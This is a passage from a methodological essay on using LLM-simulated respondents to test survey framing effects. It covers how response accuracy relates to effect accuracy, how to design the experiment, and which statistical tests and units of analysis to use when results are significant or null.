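Treating the personas, rather than the questions, as the sample would have made almost any difference between prompts look statistically significant, because drawing a new set of 5,441 personas changed the average divergence by only about 0.0008 (one standard deviation). Ten questions are a small sample of the questions a pollster might ask, however many simulated respondents answer them.

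### Whether accurate answers mean accurate effects

When human answers are available for only one wording, a modeler might hope that a simulation that matches them will also respond correctly to the other wording. Li and Ji (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku to simulate all 59,508 participants, from 62 countries, in an experiment on climate attitudes. Each participant had received either one of eleven interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations, or none.

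Li and Ji compared each of these interventions with no intervention rather than with an opposite wording, so the interventions are not frames in the sense used here, although two have "framing" or "reframing" in their names. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a task in which participants' work led to trees being planted, all converted to scales from 0 to 100.

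Li and Ji calculated two errors for each country. The response error is the average absolute difference between a simulated respondent's answer and the real participant's. The effect error is the absolute difference between the simulated and human effects of an intervention. The correlation between the two errors was 0.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.19. For GPT-4o-mini, only three countries were among both the ten with the smallest response errors and the ten with the smallest effect errors. Chance alone would produce one or two.

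The true correlation may be somewhat stronger. With 62 countries and twelve conditions, there were only about 80 people per condition in each country, so the human effects are imprecise, which would weaken any correlation with them. Li and Ji also compared the language models with two ordinary regression models, which learn from real participants' answers. The response errors were similar, at 24 to 26 points for the language models and 23 to 24 for the regressions, but the effect errors were 8.7 to 9.4 points for the language models and only 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. Noise in the human effects doesn't explain that gap, because both kinds of model were compared with the same human effects.

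Choosing a prompt by its response error often increased the effect error. Li and Ji first tried several prompts on participants who had received no intervention, as a modeler without experimental data would have to. One of the prompts they selected added the real answers of six similar participants. In the full test, this prompt had the lowest response error on all three models, but it raised the effect error in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, the effect error of Claude's predictions for the tree-planting task rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt told the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and norms before answering. Its results on response error were mixed, but it lowered the effect error in 8 of 9 combinations.

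The identity for signed errors helps explain this. The error in an effect depends only on how the average signed error differs between conditions. Response error mostly reflects how badly the model misjudges individuals, and those mistakes can be large in both conditions yet cancel out when one average is subtracted from the other. In Li and Ji's main experiment, the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in response error, while the prompt and its interaction with the type of outcome together accounted for 21 to 65 percent of the variation in effect error. Response error therefore gives modelers little basis for choosing a prompt.

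This result may not apply fully to opinion polls, because the largest errors came from the tree-planting task, which measures behavior. Response errors on belief and policy support were smaller, around 15 to 18 points for the language models, though Li and Ji found the same mismatch between response and effect errors within each outcome. All three models were also small, and much stronger models have come out since. However, two further climate experiments, with 20,785 participants in total, also showed no consistent relationship between the two kinds of error.

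Li and Ji came closest to a framing test when they edited three of the interventions to weaken or reverse their persuasive content. Reversing the message about scientific consensus reduced GPT-4o-mini's overestimate of its effect on climate belief by about 4.5 points, which shows that the model was responding to the direction of the argument. The smaller overestimate isn't evidence of greater accuracy, though, because no participant had read the reversed message and the model's estimate was still compared with the original message's effect on people.

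Digital twins show a similar mismatch. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* cites an earlier study in which twins reached 72 percent accuracy on individual answers but replicated only about half of the experimental effects tested.

### Right about the difference, wrong about the levels

The opposite can also happen. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, asked three models to answer as younger and older adults in four European countries, and compared the resulting loneliness scores, which run from 3 to 9, with those from a 2022 survey. The study compares two age groups, whereas a framing study would compare two wordings, but the arithmetic is the same. The error in the age gap is the older group's signed error minus the younger group's.

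In France, people aged 18 to 34 had an average loneliness score of 5.05 and those aged 65 or older averaged 4.06, a gap of about −1.00. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 4.34 and 3.40, understating loneliness by about 0.7 points in both groups, so its gap of −0.93 was nearly right. Mistral Small 4 was almost exactly right about younger French adults but overstated older adults' loneliness by nearly 2 points, which reversed the gap.

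DeepSeek's figure is a little uncertain because, under one of the three prompts, fewer than 45 of the 50 simulated older adults in each country gave usable answers.

The best method can depend on whether the modeler needs the mean for each group or the gap between groups. Li and colleagues also had DeepSeek estimate the distribution of scores in each age group directly, without simulating individual people. For France, this reduced the average error in the two group means from about 0.69 to 0.31 points, but increased the error in the gap between them from 0.06 to 0.62 points.

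The choice of human benchmark also made a large difference. A second survey of the same population, which recruited people from online consumer panels, put the French gap at −0.52. DeepSeek's gap was almost twice as large. The same problem arises when comparing accuracy between frames if the human responses to the positive and negative wordings come from different surveys, because differences between the surveys would look like differences in accuracy. Randomly assigning people from a single sample to the two wordings avoids this.

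### Comparisons with real answers

Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026), in *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, come close to testing whether accuracy differs by frame. They created simulated versions of 514 German survey participants and asked GPT-4o mini how strongly each would support a party that wanted to phase out new combustion-engine cars. Each simulated respondent started from the participant's real answer and updated it over 16 simulated quarters, after reading summaries written in either a climate-forward or a neutral style.

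The style of the summaries affected the results. With German prompts, the neutral summaries moved more simulated respondents to the highest level of support, while with English prompts they left answers more spread out. But the human survey took place only once, in the summer of 2025, and did not record people's answers after reading either kind of summary, so Torkayesh and colleagues could not show which style was more accurate.

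Two of the studies that gave people and models the same wordings report enough data to calculate the model's accuracy under each one. In the experiment on rating a medicine, ChatGPT's ratings were 0.2 points below people's average after the positive description and 0.6 points below it after the negative one, so ChatGPT was 0.4 points more accurate under the positive wording on a seven-point scale. Its ratings were too low overall and changed more with the wording than people's did, so its errors were larger under the negative wording. This result comes from one question and an early version of ChatGPT, whose whole-number ratings alone could produce errors of this size.

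The other comparison involves a policy, universal basic income. Pohl and colleagues measured how far people's support for it fell after they read comments about it. They had models predict each person's second rating from the first, so any error in the predicted fall is also an error in the predicted second rating.

| Model | Signed error, favorable statement | Signed error, unfavorable statement | Gap in absolute errors | Error in framing effect |
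|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.11 | +0.31 | 0.20 | −0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.07 | +0.23 | 0.16 | −0.30 |

Both models were more accurate with the favorable statement. Because the errors for the two wordings have opposite signs, the gap in absolute errors is only about half the size of the error in the framing effect. A researcher who looked only at absolute accuracy would therefore underestimate how badly the models handled the wording. The evidence is weak, however, because basic income was the topic on which the models responded most clearly to wording. On another topic, the gap might vanish or reverse.

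Gaps this small could also come from details of the prompt unrelated to framing. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 real respondents and shuffled the order of the details in each profile 100 times, keeping the questions the same. On each of the 30 policy questions, the highest and lowest estimates of support differed by 6 to 20 points. This range grows with the number of shuffles, so the standard deviation is more informative, and it was about 2 points for a typical question. Some of this variation may be randomness in the model's answers, which would appear even with a fixed order.

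Two runs with independently shuffled profiles would therefore often differ by about 3 points, which is as large as many human framing effects. If a modeler used one order for the positive wording and another for the negative, the simulation could seem more accurate under one frame just because of the order. Using the same profile text for both wordings removes that difference, though the result may still depend on the order chosen. Repeating the comparison with several orders would show how much the result varies with order.

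## Designing the experiment and choosing the statistical test

Suppose a polling firm wants to use simulated respondents to test the wording of its questions about public policy. It first wants to know whether positive and negative wording affect the model's answers as they affect people's, and whether the simulation is less accurate with one wording than the other. The firm will write a positive and a negative description of each policy, present them to people and to simulated counterparts of those people, and compare the answers.

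### Writing the scenarios

A test that uses only one or two pairs can easily mislead. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o still showed framing effects of 11 and 15 points with access to two cards of background detail. Almost all of this came from a single text, the disease outbreak worded as certain deaths. Without the outbreak, the effects were 3 points or less. Testing only the outbreak, or only the other three topics, would have led to a very different conclusion.

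The firm should therefore decide which policies it wants to draw conclusions about, such as all the bills introduced in a state legislature last year, and pick scenarios from that list at random. Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, recommend this for experiments on people. When they applied it to party cues, the size of the effect varied considerably between policies.

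Both wordings in a pair should give the same facts in the same order, with the same answer options. That may not be enough, because a model can fill in details the text leaves out. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) gives the example of a model that reads that a product costs $8 instead of $5 and assumes competitors' prices have risen too. A model that reads "5 percent will be unemployed" might likewise assume a weaker economy than one that reads "95 percent will have a job." Giving the current unemployment rate in both versions would leave the model less to guess.

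A cheap pilot can catch some of these problems. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which 50 simulated participants reason through a draft questionnaire, and a second step searches their reasoning for questions that people could read in different ways. The firm could run both wordings of each pair through such a tool and drop the pairs that seem to describe two different programs. After that, it should leave the questions unchanged. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) fixed its 18 pairs of questions before the first run and added none after seeing the results.

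### Assigning people to frames

Each person reads one wording of each scenario. The firm picks the wording at random, separately for each scenario, so that everyone sees some positive and some negative wordings. The person's simulated counterpart gets the same wordings.

Matching the counterparts in this way removes some chance error. Suppose more Democrats than Republicans happen to read the positive description of a jobs program. Human support under that wording will be a little too high, for reasons unrelated to framing. If the simulated respondents follow the same assignment, their group has the same surplus of Democrats, and most of the resulting error cancels when the firm compares the two framing effects.

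The model can also answer the other wording in a fresh session, which takes little extra compute and shows how each simulated respondent's answer shifts. These extra answers help test whether the simulation reacts to wording at all, but they should not count toward the individual accuracy scores, because the real person never answered that version.

The two wordings also need about the same number of human answers, because sampling error in the human average makes even a perfect simulation look slightly wrong. With 250 people per wording and support near 50 percent, a perfect simulation would appear to miss by about 2.5 points on a typical question. If only 60 people had read the negative wording, it would appear to miss by about 5 points there, and would seem less accurate under negative wording only because the human sample was smaller.

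Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, measured the noise in their human data. They repeatedly split 1,161 respondents to a Baltimore survey into random halves and compared how the halves ranked 22 questions. The halves agreed almost perfectly on which questions had high average answers (a rank correlation of 0.98), but much less on which questions divided conservatives and liberals (0.35). Even a perfect simulation would fall well short of a perfect score when compared with such a noisy ranking.

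### Harmless rewordings and other controls

Almost any change to a prompt shifts a model's answers, so the firm needs to know how large a shift to expect from a change that shouldn't matter. For each wording, it writes two or three paraphrases that keep the facts and the frame. It then compares two paraphrases of the same wording the same way it compares the positive wording with the negative one. The difference is a placebo effect, which should average near zero over many scenarios.

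Researchers should compare the average framing effect across scenarios with the average paraphrase effect. A paraphrase may raise the answers to one scenario by 10 points and lower those to the next by 10, which cancels out in the average, while a real framing effect shifts answers mostly in one direction. A framing effect of 4 points averaged over 40 scenarios can therefore be convincing even if some individual paraphrases caused larger shifts.

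Paraphrases also show how much a result depends on exact wording. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario. When the models had no cards to read, the framing effect differed between the most and least sensitive versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

Two more controls come from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). One is a null test, which compares two batches of answers from the same model and should find no difference. If it often finds one, the analysis is producing false alarms. The other is a positive control, which uses a change known to have an effect to check that the method can detect it. For the polling firm, comparing "welfare" with "assistance to the poor" would be a good positive control because the wording has such a large effect on people's answers.

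The firm should also vary the features of the prompt that it doesn't care about. For example, it can randomize the order of the answer options separately for each run. In one of Li and colleagues' checks on the age gap in loneliness, reversing the options turned one model's gap in France from positive to negative, though with only six draws per group this could be partly chance. The firm should also use several prompts, because the way a question is asked can change the result too. DeepSeek's nearly correct age gap in France was an average over three ways of asking the question. Their errors were 0.545, −0.195 and −0.165 points, which average to about 0.06, but any one prompt alone would have been off by at least 0.165 points.

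Finally, the firm should test several models and record the exact version of each. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) cites a study in which two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo disagreed on 27 percent of multiple-choice opinion questions. If the firm ran all the positive wordings in March and all the negative ones in April, an unannounced update could look like a framing effect. The firm can avoid this by alternating between the wordings.

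### Writing down the analysis first

Simulated answers are so easy to generate that a researcher can try dozens of analyses in an afternoon and report the most interesting one. To prevent this, the researcher should decide in advance on the main comparison, the accuracy measure, the unit of analysis, the number of answers, and the smallest effect of interest.

The plan should also cover small decisions, such as what to do with unusable answers. Wang and Zhang collected 1,640 answers to each of their two prompts. Of these, 98 were unusable under the individual wording and 166 under the collective one. They kept the unusable answers in the total and found a shift of 64.5 points toward option B. Excluding them would have made the shift 72 points.

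Weighting is another such decision. Chandramouli and Gernand's plan pooled all versions of their scenarios, which counted the original scenarios three times as heavily as the mirrored ones. With that weighting, GPT-4.1's framing effect was reliably below their 10-point threshold once the model could read two cards. When they counted every topic equally in both frames, the model needed four cards. They reported both results, so readers can see how much the weighting matters. They wrote the plan after 360 early runs but before the other 11,160.

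Bafna and colleagues built simulated versions of 1,271 people from the 2025 wave of the Baltimore survey and had GPT-4.1 answer 22 questions that were new in 2026. In July 2026, before the new wave went out, they registered the predicted values, the tests and the thresholds for success. Nobody had yet answered the questions, so the model can't have memorized the results. The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well (a correlation of 0.71) but did not pass the test for ranking them by how much answers varied (0.31, p = 0.079). A framing study could likewise register the simulated effect for every pair before the human survey begins.

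Prompts usually need some trial and error, which is hard to fit into a fixed plan. Lin suggests registering one plan for developing and checking the prompts, then an updated plan for the main experiment. The firm should develop its prompts on scenarios that it won't use in the final test. Otherwise it may choose a prompt that happens to suit the test scenarios.

### Matching the test to the data

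Every statistical test has a null hypothesis, a statement that the data may contradict. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions are true. The table lists the common tests for a study of two wordings.

| Data | Test | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Support/oppose, different respondents for each wording | Chi-square | The share supporting is the same under both wordings |
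| Support/oppose, same personas under both wordings | McNemar | Switches in each direction are equally likely |
| Ratings, different respondents for each wording | t-test | The average rating is the same |
| Ratings, different respondents for each wording | Mann–Whitney | The whole distribution of ratings is the same |
| One difference per scenario pair | Paired t-test | The average difference over scenarios is zero |
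| One difference per scenario pair | Wilcoxon signed-rank | The differences are symmetric around zero |
| People and simulation, both wordings | Frame-by-source interaction | The framing effect is the same in both |

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, give an example that suits the chi-square test. They asked GPT-4 to count how often the word "mango" appeared in lists of ten items, and phrased the question in two ways. GPT-4 was right 445 times out of 500 with one phrasing and 483 times out of 500 with the other. A chi-square test gives p = 0.000006, so a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The test fits because every trial used a new list, so there was no natural way to pair answers across the two phrasings.

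When the same personas answer both wordings, the chi-square test wastes information. Suppose 300 of 500 simulated respondents support a program under the positive wording and 282 under the negative one. Treated as separate groups, these give p = 0.25. But suppose only 42 of the 500 changed their answer, 30 of them from support to opposition as the wording became negative and 12 the other way. McNemar's test looks only at those who switched:

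(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 7.7

This corresponds to p = 0.006. The framing effect is 3.6 points in both analyses, but pairing removes the large differences between personas that are unrelated to wording.

For ratings, the t-test is usually a better choice than the Mann–Whitney test, because the framing effect is a difference in averages. The Mann–Whitney test can reject its null hypothesis even when the averages are equal, if the ratings are distributed differently under the two wordings.

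More seriously, the tests that compare individual answers show only whether wording matters for the scenarios tested, but the firm wants to know about policies it hasn't tested yet.

### Why thousands of answers are not thousands of observations

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized his field for a mistake he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball and colleagues explain it with a thought experiment Clark took from Edmund Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One researcher picks some nouns and some verbs, tests many people, and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Each result would probably hold up with new participants, because some words are harder to spell than others. But neither shows anything about nouns and verbs in general, because the researchers sampled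 words as well as people and their tests accounted only for the sampling of people.

Policy scenarios correspond to the words in Coleman's argument. The mistake is easier to make with language models, because a model can produce thousands of answers to the same few scenarios. An example with invented figures shows how much this matters.

Suppose the firm wants to estimate the difference in accuracy between frames. It writes 10 scenario pairs and collects 500 independent answers to each wording of each pair, 10,000 in all. It scores each simulated answer by whether it matches the real person's, and about 50 percent match. The true difference in accuracy varies across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

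If the firm pools all the answers, it has 5,000 per wording. A yes/no score with an average near 50 percent has a standard deviation of 50 points, so the standard error of the difference is:

√(50²/5,000 + 50²/5,000) = 1.0 point

This allows for the luck of the draw in the answers but not in the scenarios. Ten other scenarios would have had other true differences, and their average would vary with a standard error of 6/√10, or about 1.9 points. Combining the two sources gives:

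√(1.9² + 1.0²) ≈ 2.1 points

Suppose the simulation is 3 points more accurate under the positive wording. The pooled analysis gives p = 0.003. A paired t-test on the ten scenario differences would typically have a standard error of about 2.1 points, which gives p = 0.2. The pooled analysis correctly shows that the model was more accurate on *these ten* pairs, but the data don't establish that it would be more accurate on another ten.

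The firm can't solve this by adding personas, because that reduces only the part of the error that comes from answers. Even with infinitely many personas, the standard error would be 1.9 points. The table shows what happens if the firm collects more answers or spreads them over more scenarios.

| Scenario pairs | Answers per wording and pair | Total answers | Standard error, scenarios sampled (points) |
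|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 10,000 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 125 | 10,000 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 10,000 | 1.2 |

Collecting more answers makes the pooled analysis more misleading. If the average accuracy difference over all policies were exactly zero, a pooled test on 10,000 answers would still be significant about 36 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. With 100,000 answers to the same ten pairs, the rate would be about 75 percent. These rates are in line with older work on experiments with words. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found by simulation that false positives can be at least ten times as common as intended in extreme cases.

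To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, the firm would need a little over 40 pairs, with 500 answers per wording and pair. If each person answers 20 scenarios, that takes about 2,000 people. Forty pairs may seem like a lot because researchers often accept far fewer stimuli than people. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that most brain-imaging researchers would question an experiment with five people per condition, yet routinely use about that many stimuli. For reaction-time experiments, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 items. That figure doesn't carry over directly to opinion surveys, but the balance between people and items is sensible.

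The right unit depends on what the researcher wants to generalize to. Lin distinguishes the unit of observation (one answer to one question) from the unit of analysis, the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. With twenty answers from one model to one prompt, we learn more about that model and prompt, but we don't add a model or a scenario to the sample. Wang and Zhang collected 3,280 answers from 82 models, which is a good sample of models, but they used only one pair of wordings. Bafna and colleagues treated each question as one observation, so they had 22 observations from well over 20,000 simulated answers. Their correlation of 0.71 therefore had a wide 95 percent interval, from 0.34 to 0.90.

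Many published evaluations of language models still ignore such groupings. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times as large as the ones researchers usually report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

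### One model for all the answers

Averaging each scenario's answers and running a paired test is simple and hard to get wrong. A mixed model, which analyzes the individual answers while allowing for the ways they are grouped, can handle more complicated designs. For the question of whether people and simulated respondents react equally to wording, the core of the model is:

answer = b₀ + b₁ × frame + b₂ × source + b₃ × frame × source

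Frame is 1 for the positive wording and 0 for the negative one, and source is 1 for simulated answers and 0 for human ones. The human framing effect is b₁, the simulated one is b₁ + b₃, and the frame-by-source interaction b₃ is the difference between them. If human support is 60 percent under the positive wording and 50 percent under the negative, while simulated support is 65 and 45 percent, then b₁ and b₃ are both 10 percentage points. The null hypothesis is that b₃ is zero. The gap in signed errors between frames also equals b₃, so the same test applies to it.

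The firm then adds random effects for scenarios, personas and models. A random effect treats the scenarios in the study as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. The statistical model has to let three things vary from scenario to scenario: the overall level of support, the framing effect, and the gap between the human and simulated framing effects. In the ten-scenario example, letting only the level vary would give a standard error close to 1.0 again, and the firm would in effect repeat the pooled analysis without noticing. Lin's short starter program lets only levels vary, though an accompanying note recommends adding varying effects where the condition changes within items, as it always does in a framing study.

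Some of these terms need more data than the firm may have. *DEPART* (2026), which compares models across languages, had only one score for each combination of model, benchmark and language, so it left out the three-way interaction, which would have been indistinguishable from noise. The firm will have the same problem if it gets a single answer per persona, scenario and model, and repeating some of the questions would solve it. Lin suggests having about 20 groups (here, models) before trusting estimates of how much they vary, and treating results from fewer than five models as purely descriptive. A firm with six models would do better to report each one separately.

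In simple designs, the mixed model adds little. Mandujano Reyes (2026) shows in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that a mixed model comparing two language models on the same questions reproduces the standard errors of a paired test. The same logic applies to two wordings of the same scenarios, so a paired t-test is a useful check. If the two disagree, the mixed model is probably missing a term.

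For yes/no answers, many researchers use a logistic version of the mixed model, which measures effects in log-odds instead of percentage points. This can reverse the comparison between people and simulations. Suppose negative wording lowers support from 60 to 50 percent among people and from 98 to 95 percent in the simulation. The human effect is more than three times as large in percentage points (10 versus 3), but the simulated effect is more than twice as large in log-odds (0.95 versus 0.41). Both scales are valid, but a pollster who reports percentages should compare effects in percentage points and say so in the plan.

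### Reshuffling and resampling

Permutation tests and the bootstrap rely less on formulas. In a permutation test with ten scenario pairs, the firm can swap the labels "positive" and "negative" within any of the pairs, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements. If the labels made no difference, all of these arrangements would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of them with an average difference at least as far from zero as the observed one.

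Some studies have too few scenarios for any result to be significant on this test. With five pairs there are only 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Chandramouli and Gernand collected more than 11,000 answers but used only four topics, so their smallest possible p-value would be 0.125.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data. In a clustered bootstrap, the researcher draws whole scenarios, each with all of its answers and paraphrases. The choice of unit to draw determines which kind of uncertainty the interval covers. For the models' answers, Chandramouli and Gernand drew individual runs, so, as they point out, their intervals mainly reflect how much the answers would change if they reran the same prompts. For the students, they drew whole participants, keeping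 each person's four decisions together.

A clustered bootstrap needs a reasonable number of clusters. With ten scenarios, a simple version gives intervals that are too narrow, about a fifth narrower than those from the paired t-test. Lin recommends the bootstrap as a check on other methods, not as a remedy for having few clusters.

### Significant in people but not in the model

A significant framing effect in people but not in the model, or the reverse, doesn't show that the model reacts differently from people. Researchers often draw this conclusion after testing the two effects separately.

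*The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) gives the example of two studies, one estimating an effect of 25 and the other an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect is clearly significant (2.5 standard errors from zero) and the second is not (1 standard error). But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the two studies are quite compatible with a single true effect. Even p-values that look far apart may not reflect different effects. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares p = 0.2 with p = 0.005. If two identical experiments gave those results, their estimates would differ by only about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference.

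This mistake is especially tempting with simulations because human samples are small and simulated ones are huge. Gaines's 5-point gap on the disease problem had a margin of error of about 8 points, so it wasn't significant. The same gap in a simulation with a margin of error of 1 point would be highly significant. Someone comparing the p-values would report that the model is sensitive to framing and people aren't, although the two estimates are identical. This is one reason matching on direction and significance is what Hullman and colleagues call a coarse form of validation.

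Chandramouli and Gernand's student data show how to do this properly. The loss scenarios had significantly fewer safe choices among decisions that students made after opening at most one information card (p < 0.001), but there was no detectable difference among decisions made after opening two or more (p = 0.40). These two results alone don't show that reading more removes the effect, so Chandramouli and Gernand also tested whether the two effects differed. They got p = 0.03 with one method and p = 0.06 with another, and concluded that the evidence for a difference was weak. The equivalent for the polling firm is to report b₃ with its confidence interval.

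### Correcting for many tests

A firm that asks three questions about each of six models runs 18 tests. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, it would have a 60 percent chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level. Several methods correct for this, some more strictly than others. Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.005, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.300.

The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With four tests, the threshold here is 0.0125, and only the smallest p-value passes. Neumann and colleagues used this correction for 20 tests, which gave a threshold of 0.0025. The Holm procedure also keeps the chance of *any* false positive below 5 percent, but it can detect more real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here two results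 pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It finds the largest p-value that is below its rank times 0.05/4, and passes that result and all those with smaller p-values. Here three results pass.

Lin recommends choosing one or a few main tests in advance and applying Holm to those. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a longer but limited list of exploratory tests. If the researcher keeps trying new prompts with no clear limit, Lin would report estimates and intervals and make no claims about significance. But correcting for multiple tests doesn't fix the wrong unit of analysis. In the ten-scenario example, the pooled p-value of 0.003 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 16 tests.

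### Trying every reasonable prompt

Even a careful plan commits the firm to one main prompt among many equally defensible ones. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) notes that researchers choose prompts, models, settings and ways of extracting answers with little general guidance, and often report these choices inconsistently. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, compared 252 ways of producing a simulated sample and found that a very small number of decisions could dramatically change how well it matched human data.

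A specification curve shows how much such choices matter. The researcher lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs every combination (or a random selection), and sorts the estimates from lowest to highest. A chart below the curve marks which options produced each estimate. If the framing effect is positive under nearly every combination, it probably doesn't depend on an incidental detail of the prompt. If it changes sign, the chart may show which choice is responsible. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) contains a curve of 4,392 analyses that AI agents produced from one survey data set on immigration and welfare. Some estimates were positive and others negative, and no single choice separated the two groups.

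Crainic, Yee and Koh applied the method to prompts in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They combined choices of model, persona, question framing, system instructions, temperature (how random the model's answers are) and number of worked examples into 2,592 possible specifications. They analysed 600 specifications for three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans went in the same direction in 95 percent of specifications on two of the questions and 83 percent on the third.

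They also estimated how much of the variation in answers came from each choice. On gun control, question framing accounted for 16 percent and the choice of model for 6.5 percent. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. This is more evidence that a firm can't use one topic to learn how sensitive a simulation is to wording. The percentages also depend on which options the researchers included, since adding one extreme wording would increase the share for framing.

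A specification curve is easy to overinterpret. Its hundreds of estimates come from the same models and the same few survey questions, so they aren't independent, just as thousands of answers to ten scenarios aren't. A simulation can also be consistent across prompts and still be inaccurate. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the simulated gap between the parties was 1.7 to 2.2 times the real one.

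## How to read effect sizes when the result is null

Suppose the polling firm runs its test on ten policies, with 500 simulated answers to each wording. The simulation matches people's answers 1.0 percentage point more often under the positive wording. With policies as the unit of analysis, the standard error is 2.1 points, and a paired t-test gives p = 0.65. These data would also fit a true difference of 5 points, so they don't show that wording had no effect on accuracy.

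Researchers often misread a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied only on a nonsignificant result.

### What p above 0.05 leaves open

A p-value of 0.65 means the firm's result would be unsurprising if wording didn't affect accuracy. The result may be just as unsurprising if wording has a modest effect, but the p-value doesn't measure that.

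A confidence interval does address it. The 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 2.26 standard errors. (The multiplier is larger than the familiar 1.96 because ten policies give only a rough idea of how much the differences vary.)

1.0 ± 2.26 × 2.1 = −3.8 to 5.8 points

If the firm repeated the study many times with new policies, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true average difference. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) describe an interval as the set of values that the data have not refuted. Here that set includes zero, a 5-point advantage for the positive wording, and a 3-point advantage for the negative wording.

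The study was also unlikely to detect a modest difference. Statistical power is the probability of a significant result when the true effect has a given size. With ten policies, the study has 80 percent power only if the true difference is at least about 6.7 points. If the true difference is 3 points, power is about 24 percent, so roughly three out of four such studies would produce a null result.

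### Where a null can come from

The first possibility is that there is no effect, or almost none. This is a problem in a simulation if real people would react to the change in wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models did not react as people do to small rewordings that changed a text's meaning. As Cummins describes the experiment, people changed their moral judgments to fit the new meaning, while the models rated both versions nearly the same. A pollster who saw only the models' answers might have concluded that the rewording was harmless.

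The most familiar explanation for a null result is too little data, which is easy to overlook in simulations because they produce so many answers. The firm has 10,000 answers but only ten policies, just as the earlier study of socially approved answers had only ten questions, so the prompt effects the firm failed to establish could still be real.

A null result can also occur because answers are already near one end of the scale. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes this problem in educational testing, where nearly all simulated examinees get easy questions right, whatever the questions' other features. The same happens in a poll when almost every persona already supports a program. In *More than meets the ITT*, a guide to nonsignificant survey experiments, Kane (2024) recommends checking the control group's average answer and using response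 scales with more extreme options. Checking the probabilities the model assigns to each answer can also help. In the firm's study, about half of the simulated answers match, so a ceiling on accuracy does not explain the null result.

Finally, opposite effects may cancel out. In Pohl and colleagues' experiment on changing beliefs, GPT-5 Mini's predictions of people's final ratings had an average signed error only 0.01 points from zero (p = 0.75), but the average absolute error was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, the second largest of the six main models. When they split the data by topic, they also found differences between people and models that had canceled out in the total.

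The firm can check for this by looking at how much its ten differences vary. With 500 answers per wording, chance alone would give them a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The observed standard deviation is 6.8, which implies that the true differences between policies have a standard deviation of about 6 points. If the true average were 1.0 and the differences followed a bell curve, wording would change accuracy by more than 5 points on about four policies in ten. The choice of wording could therefore matter a great deal for a particular bill even if the average difference is close to zero.

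If the firm wants to find the source of this variation, it should register the comparisons in advance, as Kane advises. An obvious one is between liberal and conservative policies.

Inattentive respondents can also produce misleading nulls in human surveys. Kane reports that estimates of the share of inattentive respondents in survey experiments often range from 15 to 40 percent. If a wording moves attentive people by 10 points and 30 percent of the sample ignores it, the measured effect is 7 points. Simulations don't include this inattention, so a model that perfectly predicted attentive people's answers would appear to exaggerate the effect.

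### Four measures of effect size

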